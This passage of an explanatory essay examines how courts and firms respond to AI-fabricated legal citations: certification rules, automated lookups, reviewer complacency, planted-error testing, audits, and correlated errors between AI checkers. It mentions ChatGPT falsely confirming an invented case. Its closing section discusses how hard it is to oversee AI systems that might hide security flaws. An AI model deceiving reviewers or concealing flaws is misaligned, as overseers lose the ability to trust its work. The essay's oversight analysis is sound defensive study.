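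The rules that courts wrote in 2026 mostly avoid this weakness by covering every filing, whether or not AI helped write it. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) explains that several of the state's judicial circuits had adopted their own disclosure and certification orders. The court replaced them with one rule and barred local courts from adding requirements about AI. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

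The Supreme Court of Texas's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require slightly more. Signers would represent that they had reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The court says it does not intend to police disputes over how to interpret real authorities. It expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but had issued no final order by 1 December, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026).

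The most demanding of these rules comes from another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing there will certify that a human has independently verified that each authority exists and supports the claim, and that the quotations and citations are accurate. Baker Botts reports that the court extended the rule to all filings after the comment period. The court had first proposed it only for filings that use AI, which is how Henderson (2026) describes it in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

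GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) gives the text of a California law, signed by the governor on 30 September, that bars court papers from containing any citation a responsible attorney has not "personally verified". Attorneys who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output and tell the court that they used it. An earlier version required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute* reports that a committee removed "read" in August.

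| Jurisdiction | What the rule requires | Does it cover a real source that doesn't support the claim? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | A human has independently verified every authority and quotation | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Florida | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | Unclear | Since 15 June 2026 |
| Texas | The signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Only if the holding is an invention | Proposed |
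| California | A responsible attorney has personally verified every citation | Unclear | From 1 January 2027 |

Florida's wording describes a result, and the other three describe something a person has done. The difference would matter for two hypothetical lawyers who cite the same invented case. Hart never looked it up, while Lowe did and found a false copy in a database. In Florida both have made a false representation, because the case doesn't exist, although a judge could decide not to penalise Lowe. In California only Hart has clearly broken the rule.

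A rule about results is easier to enforce than a rule about conduct, because the court can look up the case but can't see what the lawyer did to check it. A rule about conduct is fairer to a careful person and tells everyone else what to do, but it is easier to evade because a reviewer can have another AI do the check. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that relies on expert reviewers.

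According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, as reported by ComplexDiscovery, personal verification could make legal services more expensive because the signing attorney can't leave citation checks to junior staff. For the 7.5 hours assumed earlier for a full support check of 30 cases, the price would rise from $2,250 with a junior charging $300 an hour to $4,500 with a signing attorney charging $600. But naming one person removes the excuse available to the K&L Gates lawyers, who could suppose that colleagues at Ellis George had already checked the citations.

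California also places some of the blame on law firms, which can change the way their people work. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a firm shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add that managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI. Its proposed comment on candour would also cover authorities that a lawyer has misstated or taken out of context. The state's supreme court would have to approve these changes.

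### Whether such rules reduce errors

No good evidence shows that certification rules reduce errors. Neither the Florida order nor the Texas proposal cites any, and the rules in California and the Tenth Circuit have not yet taken effect. The existing evidence is indirect and discouraging. Lawyers who filed invented cases in US federal trial courts had certified, under Rule 11, that they had made a reasonable inquiry. But the records leave out lawyers who checked their citations because of that duty, so they can't show that certification has no effect.

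Florida could provide better evidence, because before June 2026 some of its circuits required a certificate and others didn't. Researchers could draw random samples of filings from both groups, look up every citation, and compare the share of false ones before and after each local order began. Counting sanctions would not work, because judges who have just adopted a rule probably look harder for violations. The Tenth Circuit's rule will allow a similar comparison with neighbouring courts from 2027.

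### Looking citations up automatically

A filing system can look up each citation and report any that doesn't match a real decision, without depending on the lawyer's memory or motives. This kind of check works well for invented cases. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent found all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings at or before submission, and point to a tool from Stanford and Los Angeles County that already looks for defects in requests for default judgments.

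The design depends on how complete the database is. If 10% of citations have no match, as happened with CourtListener, a brief with 30 genuine citations would get about three false alarms. A court would have to let the lawyer prove that the unmatched cases exist rather than simply reject the brief. An attached copy isn't proof, since the copies in *Mata* came from ChatGPT. Canada has a fuller free collection, CanLII, but Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't allow automated access by AI agents.

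Legal databases can also include invented cases, as Westlaw and Lexis did with *Varghese*. According to UNC Law Library, its text contained working links to other invented cases. Both companies now attach warnings to rulings that discuss false citations, and Lexis is introducing a system meant to stop an invented citation from linking to a real case.

The more serious risk is that the tool changes the reviewer's behavior. Suppose a set of drafts contains 50 fabricated citations and 50 misdescribed sources, and a reviewer working alone catches 60% of each, leaving 40 errors. If an automatic existence check first removes 95% of the fabricated citations, 2.5 of them and all 50 misdescribed sources remain, or 52.5 errors. If the reviewer still catches 60%, 21 errors are left, about half as many as without the check.

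But the reviewer may relax after seeing the tool approve the citations. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 20%, 42 errors remain, which is more than without the tool.

| Arrangement | Errors reaching the reviewer | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Existence check, then the same reviewer | 52.5 | 60% | 21 |
| Existence check, then a relaxed reviewer | 52.5 | 20% | 42 |

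With these figures, the tool does harm if the reviewer's catch rate falls below about 24%. The remaining errors would also be worse, because a judge or an opponent is less likely to notice a misdescribed source than a fabricated citation. The reviewer alone leaves 20 fabricated citations and 20 misdescribed sources, whereas the relaxed reviewer leaves 2 fabricated citations and 40 misdescribed sources.

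A more realistic reviewer gains less from the tool. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of fabricated citations and 30% of misdescribed sources, which again leaves 40 errors out of 100. With the tool and the same effort, about 35 remain, because the tool mostly removes errors that the reviewer would have found anyway. A small loss of vigilance, from catching 30% of the misdescribed sources to catching 20%, would then cancel the benefit.

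Nobody has measured how much lawyers relax after an automatic citation check, and a fall from 60% to 20% is an invented figure. The risk is well documented, and people in Skitka's flight task missed events that the computer failed to report. A designer can reduce it by replacing a green tick, which suggests that the checking is finished, with a narrower message such as "This case exists; nobody has checked whether it supports your claim." The firm could also reserve the time saved on lookups for checking whether cases support the claims they are cited for.

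### Designs that change the reviewer's work

A look-up tool does part of the checking. Other designs leave the checking to a person but change when that person checks, what they expect to find, or what they gain from finding it.

One design makes reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they have their own to compare with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways of slowing them down, one of which made them wait for the AI's suggestion. Together, the three designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a bad sign for any tool that depends on people choosing to use it.

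Deciding first may also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Recchia's participants also recorded a guess before they saw the model's answer, and most still moved a long way towards it. So the method helps reviewers who can form a good opinion on their own. A lawyer checking whether a case supports a claim could read the cited page and write down what the court decided before looking at the claim in the brief.

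An organisation can plant known errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate, which can't be calculated from the court records. Airport X-ray systems do this by inserting pictures of weapons into images of passengers' bags. A law firm could insert a false citation into some drafts, record whether the reviewer removes it, and take out any that survive before filing. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%. If the same reviewer finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 40, so about ten probably remain. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

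Medical editors have used this method on expert reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper and 3.0 in the last. Some received training, which had only a small effect. The study is much better evidence of weak review than any count of false citations, though the planted errors concerned a study's methods and took far more judgement to spot than an invented case.

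Planting errors might also improve the review it measures, because reviewers who regularly find something have less reason to stop looking. This would fit the experiments in which short bursts of common targets helped people find rare ones. The estimated share of errors that reviewers catch will be too high if planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

Random audits examine a small sample of work thoroughly. Their main effect should be on people who expect nobody to look. In the earlier example, where a lawyer had a 5% chance of being caught, checking would save the lawyer money only if being caught cost more than $150,000. If the court fully checked one brief in five at random, the chance of being caught would rise to 24%, and the break-even cost would fall to about $31,000.

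The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from outside law and AI. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average. No court could increase checks that much for every citation in every brief, so the result is better evidence that audits change behaviour than of how large the effect would be in court. Auditing a random sample of citations would also show how common the errors are.

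A reviewer whose pay depends on finding faults has a motive to look for them, as an opposing lawyer does and an author does not. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on auditors' incentives at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, had others recheck some of their readings, and later paid them for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

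The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pay for accuracy contributed. It does suggest that a partner who wants honest citation checks shouldn't let whoever wrote a brief choose its checker. Paying for each fault reported would reward false alarms. Paying for faults that somebody else confirms avoids this, and the New York award to MacMull for exposing Feldman's citations worked in much the same way.

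None of these designs helps if reviewers have far more work than they can do. Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, would limit how much work reaches them. An institution would score each submission from features that software can count, such as its pages and references, and stop admitting work beyond a fixed total. Anyone over the limit could still submit but would have to wait. In Naito's simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. However, he assumed the growth rates, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the effect on workload faded within about six years. Someone with an urgent claim could also lose their case by waiting, so he calls for a better version.

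### Why a second AI can repeat the first one's errors

Another AI can check far more than people can, but if it consults no outside source, it has little to work from except patterns like those that produced the error. It may therefore accept an invented case that follows the usual citation format. One of the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was. Feldman's three rounds of AI review didn't remove his invented cases either.

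The benefit of having a second model check the first model's citations depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose the first model gives 100 wrong citations, and the second usually accepts 10% of wrong citations. If their mistakes are independent, ten wrong citations get through. If the second model accepts 60% of the first model's wrong citations because both learned from similar text, 60 get through, even though it may rarely accept wrong citations from other sources.

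In one of the questions from which Demir had removed the correct holding, all six text-generating models, from five companies, chose the same wrong answer. A person who asked all six would have seen unanimous agreement. Demir picked this one example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

A second model can still help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Three of the four correctly answered "none of these" to the question that had misled the other six models. When he accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half. However, people had to review the disagreements, and the most cautious decision model also rejected 26% of the questions that did have a correct answer.

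Naito objects to AI checkers in general, because a person who relies on an unverified checker is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. This is true of an untested checker. But an organisation can measure how many planted errors a checker misses, just as it can with a person, and so learn how far to trust it on errors of that kind without verifying every verdict.

### Designs that need a known answer

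Most of these designs work for citations because a trustworthy record of real cases exists. Each design needs someone who knows something about the right answer, but what that person must know varies.

| Design | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|
| Automatic look-up | The right answer to every item, in a form that software can search |
| Planted errors | That the planted items are wrong, and what real errors look like |
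| Random audit | The right answer to a small sample, after a thorough check |
| Paid fault-finder | Whether a reported fault is real |
| Deciding first | Enough for the reviewer to form a sound opinion unaided |

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system has left a security flaw in a large program. No database lists the flaws in code that the system wrote yesterday, so the company can't look them up automatically. It can test its reviewers by planting flaws, but only of kinds that its engineers already understand. A high catch rate on those would be little evidence that reviewers would catch a flaw that none of the engineers would have thought of, or one that the system had hidden.

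An audit still works if experts can establish the truth about a few files by spending weeks on each. Paying someone to find faults requires less work from the company, which only has to confirm the reported flaws, but a lack of reports doesn't prove that the program is safe. Having an engineer decide first is hardly practical here, because they would have to write a comparable program before reading the AI's.

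Some questions are harder still, such as whether a new AI system will behave safely in an untested situation. Experts may disagree about a reported flaw in the argument that it will be safe there, and even a long audit may not settle the question. Other difficult judgements, such as forecasts and medical prognoses, can be checked only later. A hospital can't look up today whether an AI's prognosis is right, but it can check last year's prognoses against what happened to the patients and compare how often the reviewing doctors corrected wrong ones.
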